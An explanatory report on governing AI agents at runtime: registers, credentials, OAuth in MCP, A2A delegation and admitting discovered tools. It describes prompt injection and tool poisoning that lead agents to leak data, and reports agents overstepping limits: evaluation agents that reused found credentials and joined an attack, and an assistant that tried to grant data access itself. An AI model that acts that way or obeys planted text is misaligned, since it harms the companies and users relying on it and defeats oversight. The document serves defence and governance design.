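# How runtime governance of AI agents must change with new tool calling, persistent memory and agent-to-agent protocols

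## What runtime governance is and what its first rules assumed

Runtime governance is the set of checks that apply to an AI agent while it is working. They determine what the agent may do, under whose authority it acts and what record it leaves. An agent here is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to complete a task, such as searching a database and then writing to a customer about the result. Organizations also test and review agents before deploying them, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that this earlier work is limited because the model picks each step as it goes. The same agent may take a different route through the same task on its next run, so a reviewer has no single behaviour to verify. The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and two of its three authors list an affiliation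 with Kyvvu, a company developing a product of the kind the paper recommends.

Such systems usually centre on a policy engine, a component outside the agent that checks each proposed action against rules before it runs. Software companies now supply ready-made engines. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, for instance, presents an open-source engine that intercepts every action and, according to Microsoft, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond in 99% of cases. A policy engine can only check actions that pass through it and can only apply rules to the facts it is given, so its value depends on how the agent works.

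### How an agent works

In an example adapted from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent prepares a company's quarterly report. It reads customer records, queries a finance database, looks up prices on competitors' web pages and emails the finished report to people outside the company.

The agent does this work in a loop. The host (the application that runs the model) assembles the context, which is all the text and data the model can see when it chooses its next action. At the start, the context contains the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model reads the context and produces a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the first call might name a customer search function and give last quarter's dates. The model has no direct connection to the customer database, so the host runs the function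 and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and proposes another call. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a call, or when the host stops it.

A policy engine checks a tool call after the model proposes it and before the host executes it. It can allow the call, refuse it or hold it until a person has reviewed it. If the check ran after the host had sent an email, it could only record the damage.

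Results also accumulate in the context. The customer records that the agent fetched at the beginning are still there when the model writes the email at the end, and the model may copy from them. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but in sequence they can carry confidential data out of the company. Kaptein and colleagues argue that inspecting either step alone would miss this. They call the ordered record of an agent's steps its execution path, and they report seeing paths of anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands.

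### MCP, A2A, persistent memory and prompt injection

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a host find and call tools and data offered by separate programs, called MCP servers. The host creates a small connecting component, called a client, for each server it uses. The MCP documentation page *Architecture overview* gives an example with a calculator and a weather service. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the inputs it accepts. The client then sends `tools/call` with the weather tool's name, the city of San Francisco and a choice of units, and the server returns a sentence about the weather for the host to place in the context. A host with several servers merges their lists into one registry for the model. The lists can change while the agent is running, and a server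 can notify any client that has subscribed to these changes.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardizes the connection between two agents. Google published it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card is a file at a standard path on a web domain that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as working, completed or failed. Messages carry text or data between the agents, and an artifact is what the task produced. The agent that hands over the work sees only these objects, because A2A treats the other agent's tools, memory, model and plan as private. If the report agent delegated its competitor research to a vendor's agent, it would receive prices and a status, but it would learn which websites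 the vendor's agent had visited only if the vendor chose to include that.

Persistent memory is information an agent stores in one session and uses in a later one. The model stays the same. The host, or a tool the model calls, writes text to storage, and in a later session the host retrieves some of it and places it in the context beside the new request. Kaptein and colleagues count long-term memory among the usual components of an agent. The report agent might save the finance director's preferred layout in April and apply it in July. It might also save a customer's bank details or a false price from a web page.

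In a prompt injection, the model wrongly follows instructions contained in material the agent reads. This works because instructions and data both reach the model as text in one context, and current models do not reliably separate the two. In another scenario from Kaptein and colleagues, a customer service agent opens a support ticket in which an attacker has planted instructions, follows them and discloses account data. The report agent could read a competitor's web page that contains an instruction to attach the full customer list to the next email. Each of the newer designs makes this problem worse. MCP brings in tool descriptions and results from outside programs, A2A brings in replies from outside agents, and persistent memory can carry an injected instruction into a session that begins weeks later.

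OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Microsoft lists the ten risks as goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity abuse, supply chain risks, code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communications, cascading failures, exploitation of the trust between people and agents, and rogue agents.

### How widely organizations use the new designs

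The most prominent figures for MCP count downloads of its software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July 2026 revision, reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main kits together, and more than one billion total downloads each for the TypeScript and Python kits. Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP, wrote the same day in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that monthly downloads had "recently surpassed" 400 million, a fourfold increase this year. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic's is a threshold the count had already passed.

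Neither number counts agents. Automated build systems may fetch the same library every time they test or deploy a program, so one busy team can account for thousands of downloads, while a company that downloads a kit once may run millions of tool calls with it. The totals also omit what matters most for governance, such as how many agents can reach sensitive data and how many run behind a policy engine. Some scattered figures are closer to actual use. Anthropic lists more than 950 MCP servers in the directory for its Claude products and reports that millions of people use them every day. In the MCP project's announcement, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries his company handles each month.

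The evidence for A2A is thinner. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations supported the protocol in April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier, and that Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms. An organization can support a standard without sending a task through it, so named deployments are more informative. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes several deployments. Huawei uses A2A between Celia, its operating system's assistant, and the agents inside apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat to phone assistants so people can start messages or calls through them. Neither announcement includes a count of A2A tasks.

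All of these figures come from organizations that promote the protocols or sell products around them. They show that the designs are in use outside the laboratory and that a governance team should expect to encounter MCP in particular. They are poor evidence about the typical agent, which may still be limited. Kaptein and colleagues judged in March 2026 that most agents in companies could not yet run code without restriction.

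### The assumptions behind the first rules

Proposals for governing agents are older than both protocols. OpenAI published the white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al.) in December 2023, when GPT-4 was the reference point for what a model could do. The paper distinguishes three parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and operates the application, writes its standing instructions and routes the model's calls to tools. The user starts the agent and sets its goal. One company can fill more than one of these roles, and several companies can share one, but the deployer connects the tools and can therefore restrict them.

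Most of the controls in the paper rest on that arrangement. The user approves actions that are too important to leave to the agent, such as a large, irreversible payment. The deployer blocks some actions altogether and gives the user a ledger of what the agent has done. A second AI model can review the ledger when it grows too long for a person, and the user can shut the agent down at any time. Shavit and colleagues also mention the user's "blank slate" assumption that an agent carries nothing over from one session to the next. They say an agent might undermine it by hiding notes on the internet for its own later use, and they list this among the behaviours a monitoring system might need to catch, but developers now give agents persistent memory on purpose.

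This kind of governance depended on seven assumptions. The paper states some of them, and the rest were true of the software of the time.

| Assumption | What it allowed | Design change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| One operator runs the whole system. | One party can set and enforce every rule. | Through A2A, an agent can pass work to an agent that another company runs under its own rules. |
| Someone has reviewed the tool list in advance. | A single approval covers each tool. | Through MCP, a host can find new tools while the agent runs, and a server can alter a tool after its review. |
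| Every action is visible as a separate call. | A policy engine can check actions one by one. | An agent that writes and runs a program can take many actions inside one call. |
| No state remains after the session. | The effects of a bad input on the agent end when the session does. | Persistent memory carries text from one session into later ones. |
| The agent's identity is the user's own account. | Existing permissions apply without new ones. | An agent that works unattended or for several people has no single user whose account fits. |
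| A person can approve each step. | Human judgement stands behind every consequential action. | Long tasks and large numbers of agents produce more requests than people can read with care. |
| One log contains the complete record. | An investigator can reconstruct events from one place. | Tool servers and outside agents do part of the work and keep their own records of it. |

The 2023 paper itself questioned some of the seven assumptions. It warned that people who must approve many actions soon become unable to consider each one, and it asked how to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". It called for users to be able to stop any other agents that the first one had started. It noted that an agent could get around a blocked action by emailing a person and persuading them to take it. It also acknowledged that none of its practices covered protecting agents from hijacking by attackers,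 and that an injected instruction that misled an agent might also mislead the model monitoring it. The paper left these problems open, and several now occur routinely in the newer designs.

The assumptions still hold for some agents. Suppose the report agent has four fixed tools, runs on one company's systems and starts each quarter with an empty memory. A finance employee launches it from her own account, watches it work and approves the email before it goes out. The older controls suit this agent reasonably well. The weakness about sequences remains, but the employee can deal with it if the approval screen shows her both the email and the records the agent has read. A company whose agents are all like this has little reason to rebuild its governance around MCP or A2A.

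A small design change can invalidate several assumptions at once. If the agent hands its competitor research to a vendor's agent, the company no longer operates the whole system, the employee cannot approve the vendor's individual steps, and part of the record sits on the vendor's computers. Connecting the finance database through an outside MCP server has a similar but milder effect. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation and enforces consent, while each server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into other servers. This limits the information a careless or hostile server can obtain, but it also means that an investigator needs some way to match the host's log, which omits what the server did between the request and the reply, with the server's log, which omits the task that prompted the query.

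The assumption about accounts comes more from ordinary software practice than from the 2023 paper. Early assistants ran inside applications where the user had already signed in, and they acted through that sign-in. Shavit and colleagues treated identity as a way to trace harm. They suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier linked to an accountable person, which a bank or another outside party could demand before dealing with the agent. Such an identifier establishes who answers for the agent but does not limit what the agent can do. If the report agent signs in as the finance employee, it holds every permission she holds, perhaps including the power to change payroll, although its task requires only read access to two databases and the ability to send one email. Each database's log will then show her name beside every query, whether she or the agent made it.

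## Registering each agent and giving it its own credentials

A database log can distinguish the finance employee from her report agent only if the agent has its own identity, and someone has to record what that identity refers to. A company can do this in an agent register, a list with one entry for each agent the company runs. The service that issues credentials checks the register before giving an agent any access, and the policy engine can use the same entry when it evaluates an action.

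The report agent's entry would start with its purpose, because a reviewer needs to know what the agent is for to judge whether a permission is excessive. The entry names an owner, who answers for the agent and decides when to retire it. It also gives a risk class, which determines how thorough each review must be. An agent that reads customer records and emails outsiders belongs in a high class. The next fields describe how the developers built the agent: the exact model version, the tools and the servers that offer them, the memory stores it can read or write, and its permitted delegates, which are the other agents it may hand work to. The last field is a cryptographic hash of all the others, a short string that changes if any of them is edited.

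The owner field is easy to neglect. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a risk framework from the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organization. The risks it lists include identities that outlast their agents and dormant credentials that an attacker could use. Both are more likely when no one is responsible for closing an agent's entry.

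There is no agreed list of fields for registering an agent. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public which metadata an agent's identity needs and whether it should be fixed or change with the task, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The question matters because some agents exist for seconds and a host may start many copies of the same one. A workable compromise is to register the agent's definition once and give every running copy its own identifier that points back to that entry. This keeps the fixed facts in one place and makes it possible to tell the copies apart in the log.

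### The definition hash

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. Changing a single character of the data changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct other data that produces the same string. For an agent, the data is the definition the host loads: the standing instructions, model version, tool descriptions, memory settings and list of delegates.

The company computes the hash when a reviewer approves the agent and stores it in the register. Each time the agent starts, a component outside the agent recomputes the hash from the definition the host is about to load. If the two match, the agent receives its credentials. Suppose that in July a developer gives the report agent a tool for posting files to a shared drive. The hash no longer matches, so the agent cannot access the finance database until someone has reviewed the new version. Without this check, the agent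 would keep its April approval even though it had since gained a new tool. Kantara calls this "identity drift", meaning that an agent's capabilities grow while its authorization stays the same.

A hash depends on the order of the data, so the same tools listed in a different order produce a different hash and a false alarm. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the changelog for the July 2026 version of MCP, recommends that servers return their tools in a consistent order. The recommendation is meant to help with caching, but it also makes tool lists easier to compare. Because servers may not follow it, a company should sort the list itself before computing the hash.

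A single hash also does not show whether someone corrected a typo or added a payment tool. If both changes trigger a full review, reviewers will soon approve changes without reading them. It is better to hash each part of the definition and then the whole, so that the register shows which part changed and reviewers can repeat only the checks that depended on it.

| Change | Earlier checks that no longer hold | Checks that usually still hold |
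|---|---|---|
| New model version | Tests of the agent's behaviour and its resistance to prompt injection, and any decision to let it act unsupervised that relied on them | The review of what each tool can reach |
| New tool | The permission review, the review of where data can flow, and behaviour tests, since the new description enters the context | The security review of the existing servers |
| Memory switched on | Tests run with an empty memory, the finding that a bad input loses its effect when the session ends, and the review of what personal data the company keeps | The permission review, unless other agents share the memory store |
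| New delegate | The review of who receives company data, the limits on what the agent can bring about, and the assurance that the company's log covers the whole task | The security review of the agent's own tools |

The new tool is the hardest of these changes to review, because the danger may come from combining it with other tools. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should rate the sensitivity of data that an agent has gathered from several sources, and whether a user who may see each source may also see the combined answer. A list of permissions for each tool doesn't answer these questions, so the reviewer has to consider what the report agent could do with the new tool and each of the old ones together.

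The hash covers only the agent's definition. The definition records that the report agent has a memory store, but not what the store contains, so an agent that saved a false price in April still has the same hash in July. Adding the contents would not help, because the hash would then change after every session.

Remote services can also change without changing the hash. The operator of an MCP server can rewrite the program behind a tool but keep its name and description. A vendor can put a different model into the agent that does the competitor research, and A2A won't show the company that change. A model provider may update the model behind a general name such as "latest", which is why the register needs an exact version. If a database administrator adds payroll to the group of tables that the report agent's account can read, the agent becomes more dangerous even though its definition is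 unchanged. A company therefore needs to review agents at fixed dates as well as when a hash changes.

### Why borrowed credentials destroy accountability

Registering an agent has little effect if it then signs in as somebody else. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes common ways this happens. The simplest is giving the agent a password. If three employees and two agents share one login, the log shows the same name for all five, and the company cannot prove who made a payment or opened a health record.

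Long-lived keys have a different weakness. An API key is a string that a program sends to a service to gain access, and the service accepts it from anyone who has it. These keys often give access to the whole service and work until someone cancels them. NIST notes that people leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Agents routinely read files like these, and the post warns that an agent may use a forgotten credential to gain privileges nobody meant it to have.

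Current agents can find and use credentials left within their reach, as the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. According to Biometric Update, which cites an investigation by the evaluation organization METR, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up a channel between themselves, and around 700 joined the attack. They found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information. This happened during cybersecurity evaluations, so it is poor evidence of how often an office assistant would do the same.

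Letting an agent use the user's own account is the most convenient choice, particularly if the agent runs on her computer. But the log then records the agent's actions under her name, so if the agent deletes a folder, she cannot use the log to show that she didn't do it. NIST's solution is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to link them to the person or system that operates it.

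### An OAuth authorization, step by step

OAuth is a standard that lets an application use a service on a person's behalf without receiving her password. The application instead receives an access token, a digital credential that works for a limited time and carries a scope, the list of operations it permits. MCP builds on OAuth, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps. They run as follows when the report agent calls a finance database through an MCP server.

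1. The agent's client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a metadata file, usually with the scope the client will need, such as permission to read the ledgers.
2. The client reads the file and learns which authorization server issues tokens for this MCP server. It then fetches the authorization server's own metadata and records its issuer identifier, a web address that serves as its name.
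3. The client identifies itself. In the recommended method its ID is a web address where its developer has published a description of it. The authorization server fetches and checks the description, including the addresses to which it may send replies.
4. The client generates a random secret and opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. The request contains the scope, the address of the finance server and a hash of the secret. The employee signs in and consents.
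5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code and its issuer identifier. The client compares the identifier with the one it recorded and stops if they differ.
6. The client sends the code, the secret and the finance server's address to the authorization server, which returns an access token. Someone who had intercepted only the code could not do this, because they would lack the secret.
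7. The client attaches the token to every request. The finance server checks that the token is for this server and is still valid. After the expiry time it refuses the token.

The issuer check in step 5 guards against a mix-up attack. One MCP client may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and a malicious server could trick the client into sending it a code that a legitimate server had issued. The check on the token's destination in step 7 means that if a token for the finance server leaks to the weather server, the weather server's operator cannot use it to read the ledgers. The specification also forbids an MCP server from passing on the client's token, so the finance server needs a separate credential for any database behind it.

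This sequence is much better than a shared key, but the ID in step 3 belongs to the client application rather than to an individual agent. If a company runs ten agents in one host under a single ID, the authorization server's log does not separate them. Each agent should have its own ID, and the register should record it.

An access token's expiry time can also be misleading. A token that lasts an hour may be part of a permission that lasts for months, because the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens without asking the employee again. The agent's scopes can grow too. When the report agent attempts something its token does not cover, the server can refuse and name the missing scope, and the client then requests a new token covering both the old scopes and the new one. The employee sees a consent screen, perhaps in the middle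 of other work. An authorization server that consulted the register could refuse any scope outside the approved entry before she saw the screen.

Some agents never go through these steps. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the procedure covers only servers that a client reaches over the web. A server that runs as a local program takes its credentials from the computer's environment settings, which may well contain a long-lived key. When an agent starts at night with no user present, nobody can consent in step 4. OAuth lets such an agent obtain a token in its own name, and its permissions then depend entirely on what an administrator has allowed.

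### What SPIFFE, proof of possession and Rich Authorization Requests add

Three other standards cover parts of the problem that the basic sequence leaves open. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) covers how a running program proves what it is. Developers often paste an agent's first credential into a file. With SPIFFE, the infrastructure issues a cryptographic identity to the program instead. SPIRE, software that implements the framework, can check facts about the running program before it issues the identity, a process called attestation. A company could tie this to the register, so that only the approved version of the report agent's software receives the report agent's identity. SPIFFE does not establish which employee the agent is working for or whether its next action is sensible.

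An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so a service accepts it from anyone who presents it. Under Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), the client signs a fresh proof for each request with a private key, and the service rejects the token without that proof. An attacker who copies a token from a log cannot use it without the key. DPoP does not help if the attacker controls the agent through prompt injection, because the agent's own client will sign the harmful request.

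With Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), a client can ask for permission to take one action on one resource, whereas a scope is typically a broad label such as "read files". *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a guest article in Biometric Update by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, gives the example of viewing a single dashboard. Vuppala points out that the standard does not determine what a user may delegate. The organization has to decide that, and the service that receives the request has to enforce it.

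A company does not need all of these measures for every agent. The report agent reads confidential data using a token that could leak, so short-lived tokens and proof of possession are worth the effort. RAR would help if the agent needed only certain ledgers and the finance system could restrict access to individual ledgers, which older systems often cannot do.

### How MCP's authorization rules developed

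MCP acquired these protections gradually, so the age of a server's software is a good indication of the risk of connecting an agent to it. The first version of the specification, dated November 2024, apparently had no common authorization rules, since Model Context Protocol (2025) lists an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 as an addition in its March 2025 changelog. Before that, each server's developers had to arrange their own access control.

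The next version, of June 2025, addressed who issues a token and where it works. In its changelog, Model Context Protocol (2025) classifies MCP servers as resource servers, which accept tokens from an authorization server and must publish where to find it. A company could thus point its MCP servers to the sign-in system it already used. The same version requires clients to name the server for which they want a token because, according to the changelog, malicious servers could otherwise obtain access tokens. An agent that connects to many servers run by different operators is especially exposed to this, because one malicious server could collect a token and try it on the others.

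The November 2025 version recommended that a client with no earlier relationship to a server identify itself by the web address of its own published description, as in step 3 above, so that it can have the same identity everywhere. Under the older method, Dynamic Client Registration, the client asked each new authorization server to create an ID for it. *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), from the identity-software company Auth0, describes two other changes. Clients could ask for permissions gradually instead of all at the start, and they had to obtain the user's explicit consent before installing or running a local server.

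In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project began requiring clients to compare the issuer identifier in a response with the one they expected, and to store credentials separately for each authorization server without reusing them with another. In its post on the release candidate, the project describes the issuer check as a low-effort defence against mix-up attacks, in which a client confuses one authorization server with another. It considers these attacks more prevalent in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers. A client may still proceed without the check if the authorization server does not send its identifier and has not announced that it will. The project expects to make the identifier compulsory only in a later version. Dynamic Client Registration is now deprecated, but the project allows at least twelve months before it removes a deprecated feature, so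 companies will still encounter it well into 2027.

The July version also removed protocol-level sessions. Each request is now independent, and clients should include their name and version in it. A policy engine should treat the access token as the evidence of authority and should not rely on the client's name, because a hostile client can supply any name.

Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes apply long-established OAuth practice to a setting with more parties, and that companies can extend the identity systems they already have. This is convincing for the flaws that the changelogs describe, because each one involved a credential that could reach the wrong party or work in the wrong place, and OAuth already had a remedy. The revisions do not address whether an agent with the right credential will use it properly.

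### NIST's project and what a valid identity leaves open

NIST takes much the same view of existing standards as Tabata. Its February concept paper proposed a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. Booth and colleagues listed MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE among the standards under consideration and limited the first phase to agents inside enterprises, leaving out external agents from untrusted sources. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), Galluzzo told a conference that NIST had received about 650 responses by email and would now cover consumer uses too. He added that standards are normally much more mature when the center begins such work.

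The August post, the project's first account of what it had learned, argues that most failures in agent identity are old ones, such as shared passwords and excessive permissions. It says existing standards already allow short-lived, narrow credentials that work with only one service, but concedes that those standards will have to evolve. It also warns against making up for weak permissions with constant requests for human approval, because people soon grant them by reflex.

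On 27 October 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed this with ten tenets. Booth wrote it with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organization MITRE. This account of the tenets relies on press reports, chiefly Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), which summarizes them as a group without listing them. Under the tenets, each agent has an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people become involved when the stakes rise. What the agent is allowed to do is kept separate from what it decides to try, and its actions go into a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The tenets are a starting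 point for the center's demonstrations, and a practice guide is planned.

Several readers who commented on the August post thought this foundation was not enough. One observed that an agent is authorized at a particular moment but may later switch tools, delegate the work or find another route to its goal. Even if every identity and permission along the way is valid, the company could lose track of whether the agent is acting within its original authority. Another wrote that permissions limit an agent's reach but not what it does within that reach. Some of the commenters sell competing designs, and they offered arguments rather than measurements. Their point is still sound. The report agent may have valid tokens to read customer records and to send email, but that does not make it acceptable to email the records.

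Much of the disagreement is over how far the existing standards can stretch. Galluzzo reported that more respondents favored an evolution of these standards than a revolution. The OpenID Foundation's community group on AI and identity told NIST that agents and their users expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing (OpenID Foundation, 2026). A company can narrow that gap with RAR and similar extensions when it knows in advance which action the agent should take, but this is harder for open-ended work. Booth and colleagues asked how to establish the least privilege an agent needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and no extension to OAuth answers that question.

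Vuppala's article in Biometric Update describes an assistant taking a predictable action. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself, though nobody had attacked it or told it to. If it had been using a shared administrator account, the grant would have gone through and looked legitimate in the log.

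Vuppala recommends a design in which the user confirms one request for one dashboard, giving the agent authority that expires if unused. The agent's own connection can check access but cannot change it. A separate service grants access, and only on a recorded approval. He suggests testing the design by running the same request in different ways, each time with the same valid sign-in. In one run, the designated approver agrees and the user gains access. In another, the agent tries to grant the access directly, and the application should refuse and leave the user's permissions unchanged.

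## Approving tools that agents discover while running

The check on an agent's definition hash works when the host knows every tool before the agent starts. If an agent finds tools through MCP, its tool list may change during a task, and each new tool adds text to its context that nobody at the company wrote. The company therefore has to approve a pool of tools as well as the agent, and decide what happens when a tool in the pool changes.

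### How a tool's definition reaches the model

The host normally copies the tool definitions that a server returns into the model's context. Each definition includes a schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts and can also contain ordinary prose. For example, a weather tool's schema in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the location as a city name or zip code. The model uses all of this text to decide whether to call the tool and what to put in the call.

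A tool's description is useful only because the model acts on it. If a finance tool's description specifies dates that start with the year, the model will usually write them that way. An attacker can add a sentence to the description that directs the model to collect unrelated data and include it in a call. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, points out that they take effect while the model is planning, before any tool has run. The agent may never call the poisoned tool. A poisoned price lookup tool could change how the report agent uses its email tool, and the policy engine would register only a call to an approved tool.

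The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) describes an attack in which researchers connected one client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. That server gave a harmless description when first installed and replaced it after its second use, so a review at installation would have found nothing wrong.

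A tool's name isn't enough to identify it, because names only have to be unique within one server. Two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. The NSA describes systems that looked up tools by name in public registries or local modules and loaded an attacker's code because its name matched a legitimate tool's. The MCP specification recommends adding a server identifier to each tool name, but warns against using the name a server gives itself, since another server may have the same one. A company should record the server's verified address beside the name.

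The list can also depend on who requests it. Under the July 2026 rules, a server must not vary its list from one connection to the next, but it may limit the list to the tools that the caller's credentials permit. A reviewer who signs in as an administrator may see a different list from the one the report agent will receive, so it is safer to fetch the list with the agent's own credentials.

### Why a read-only label needs other evidence

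A tool's definition can include labels called annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post from the project, explains the four behavioural ones. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether any changes it makes are destructive, whether a call is safe to repeat, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If a label is missing, the default is the more dangerous answer.

A host that skips the approval screen for tools labeled read-only would be relying on the server's developer, who writes the labels. Nothing in MCP prevents a dishonest developer from marking a tool that deletes files as read-only. An honest developer can also mislabel a tool by mistake, for example a search tool that sends every query to another company. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but according to the post, most clients trust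 a server simply because someone installed it.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original design review how a client could use a tool label it could not trust. If a server marks its own tool as destructive, the host can ask the user for approval, and if the label is false, the user loses a few seconds. But the host needs outside evidence before it skips a check because of a label. The strongest evidence is a limit that holds even if the label is false, such as a database account without write permission.

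Annotations also describe one tool at a time, while the danger often comes from a combination of tools. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can be tricked into sending the private data out. The report agent already has all three. Another agent might have only two until it discovers a tool that supplies the third, so a reviewer should record which of the three each tool provides. In March, five proposals to add new annotations or related features to the standard were still open, including one on trust and sensitivity by GitHub and OpenAI.

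### Tool search and skills

When a host has hundreds of tools, it is impractical to load every definition at the start, because the definitions fill the context and make it harder for the model to choose a tool. With tool search, the host initially gives the model only a search function and perhaps a few common tools. The model then describes what it needs, and the host adds only the matching definitions to the context.

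Loading tool definitions only when the agent searches for them limits how much text from outside servers the model reads in any one task, but it makes approval harder. A reviewer who looks at the starting context sees a search function and little else. Two hundred searchable tools form 19,900 possible pairs, far too many to test one by one. The search also ranks tools partly by their descriptions, so a publisher can write a description that ranks a tool higher than it deserves. The host should remove everything the agent is not permitted to use before it ranks the results, and log the query, the results and the version of each definition it loads. The agent's register entry should name the approved pool of tools, because there is no longer a fixed list to hash.

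A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, for an agent to use in a particular kind of work. The host typically shows the model a short summary of each skill and loads the full instructions when a task needs them. A quarterly reporting skill might explain which ledgers to compare and include a script that draws the charts. *AGNTCon + MCPCon 2026*, McDaniel's report on an industry conference, describes MCP connections that carry both skills and tools, where the user's authorization determines which skills she receives.

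Skills need a different kind of review from tools. Instructions to the model are suspicious in a tool description, but a skill consists of such instructions, so a scanner that flags them will flag every skill. The reviewer has to judge whether each instruction serves the skill's stated purpose. Any scripts in the skill also need a code review, because they may run in the agent's own environment with access to whatever it can reach. A hash should cover every file in the package. If the instructions send the agent to a web page for further steps, the company should copy the page into the package, because the page's owner could change it at any time.

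### The admission procedure

Suppose the finance team wants the report agent to convert foreign prices using an exchange-rate tool on an outside MCP server. A reasonable procedure for approving the tool has six steps.

1. Check the publisher. The reviewer finds out who operates the server, whether anyone still maintains it and who would respond to a security problem. NSA warns that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers.
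2. Review the definition and, where available, the code. An exchange-rate tool needs two currencies and a date. A description that mentions other tools, files or passwords is a reason to reject it, and so is a schema with a field for customer names. The reviewer should also refuse a schema that relies on an outside document, because the document could change later. MCP already prohibits software from fetching such documents automatically.
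3. Test the tool in isolation. The tester runs it in a sandbox with invented data, using the same model version and the same other tools as the report agent, because a poisoned description may affect how the agent uses those. The tester records what files the tool opens and what network addresses it contacts.
4. Record a hash of the approved definition. If the company runs the server itself, it also hashes the program and the software libraries it depends on.
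5. Add the tool to a registry, the company's list of approved tools. The entry gives the server's address, the hash, an owner, the data the tool may receive and the agents that may use it. The host loads only tools in the registry, and the policy engine refuses calls to any others.
6. Check again on change. A component outside the agent recomputes the hash whenever it fetches the definition, and withholds the tool from the model if the hash differs.

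Reading a tool's description is the least reliable of these checks, because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways. Limits on what the tool can do still work when the reviewer misses something. The NSA recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's security features and sending outgoing connections through a proxy that filters them by destination.

The OWASP MCP Top 10, a separate list from OWASP's ten risks for agentic applications, covers a similarly wide range. The beta version includes tool poisoning, tampering with software dependencies, unapproved servers, exposed credentials, growing permissions and missing logs. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, cites an analysis that places only two of the ten risks in the text an agent reads. A scanner for tool descriptions therefore addresses a small part of the list.

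### A definition that changes during a one-hour cache

The July 2026 version of MCP requires servers to state in the `ttlMs` field how many milliseconds a client may reuse a tool list before fetching it again. The `cacheScope` field determines whether a shared gateway may give its stored copy to different users. According to Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, the design document for the rule, the period is only an estimate. The server may change the list before the period ends, and the client need not check for a new list until it next needs one.

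In the following example, the exchange-rate server sets the period to 3,600,000 milliseconds, or one hour. The registry holds the hash of the original definition.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The report agent's client fetches the list. | The hash matches, and the client can reuse its copy until 10:00. |
| 9:10 | The server's operator adds an optional field for the customer's name, with a sentence asking the model to fill it in. | Nothing changes for the report agent, which still has the approved definition. |
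| 9:20 | A second agent's client fetches the list for the first time. | The hash does not match, so the host withholds the tool and alerts its owner. |
| 9:30 | The report agent calls the tool in the old way. | The server accepts the call, because the new field is optional. |
| 10:05 | The report agent needs the list again. | The client fetches the new list, the hash fails, and the host withholds the tool. |

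The cache kept the new text from the report agent, but the agent still sent a request to a server that the company already had reason to distrust. To prevent this, the alert at 9:20 should suspend the tool in the registry, and the policy engine should check the registry before every call. If it checked only when the client loaded a tool list, agents could keep calling the suspended tool for up to an hour, or longer if the server set a longer cache period.

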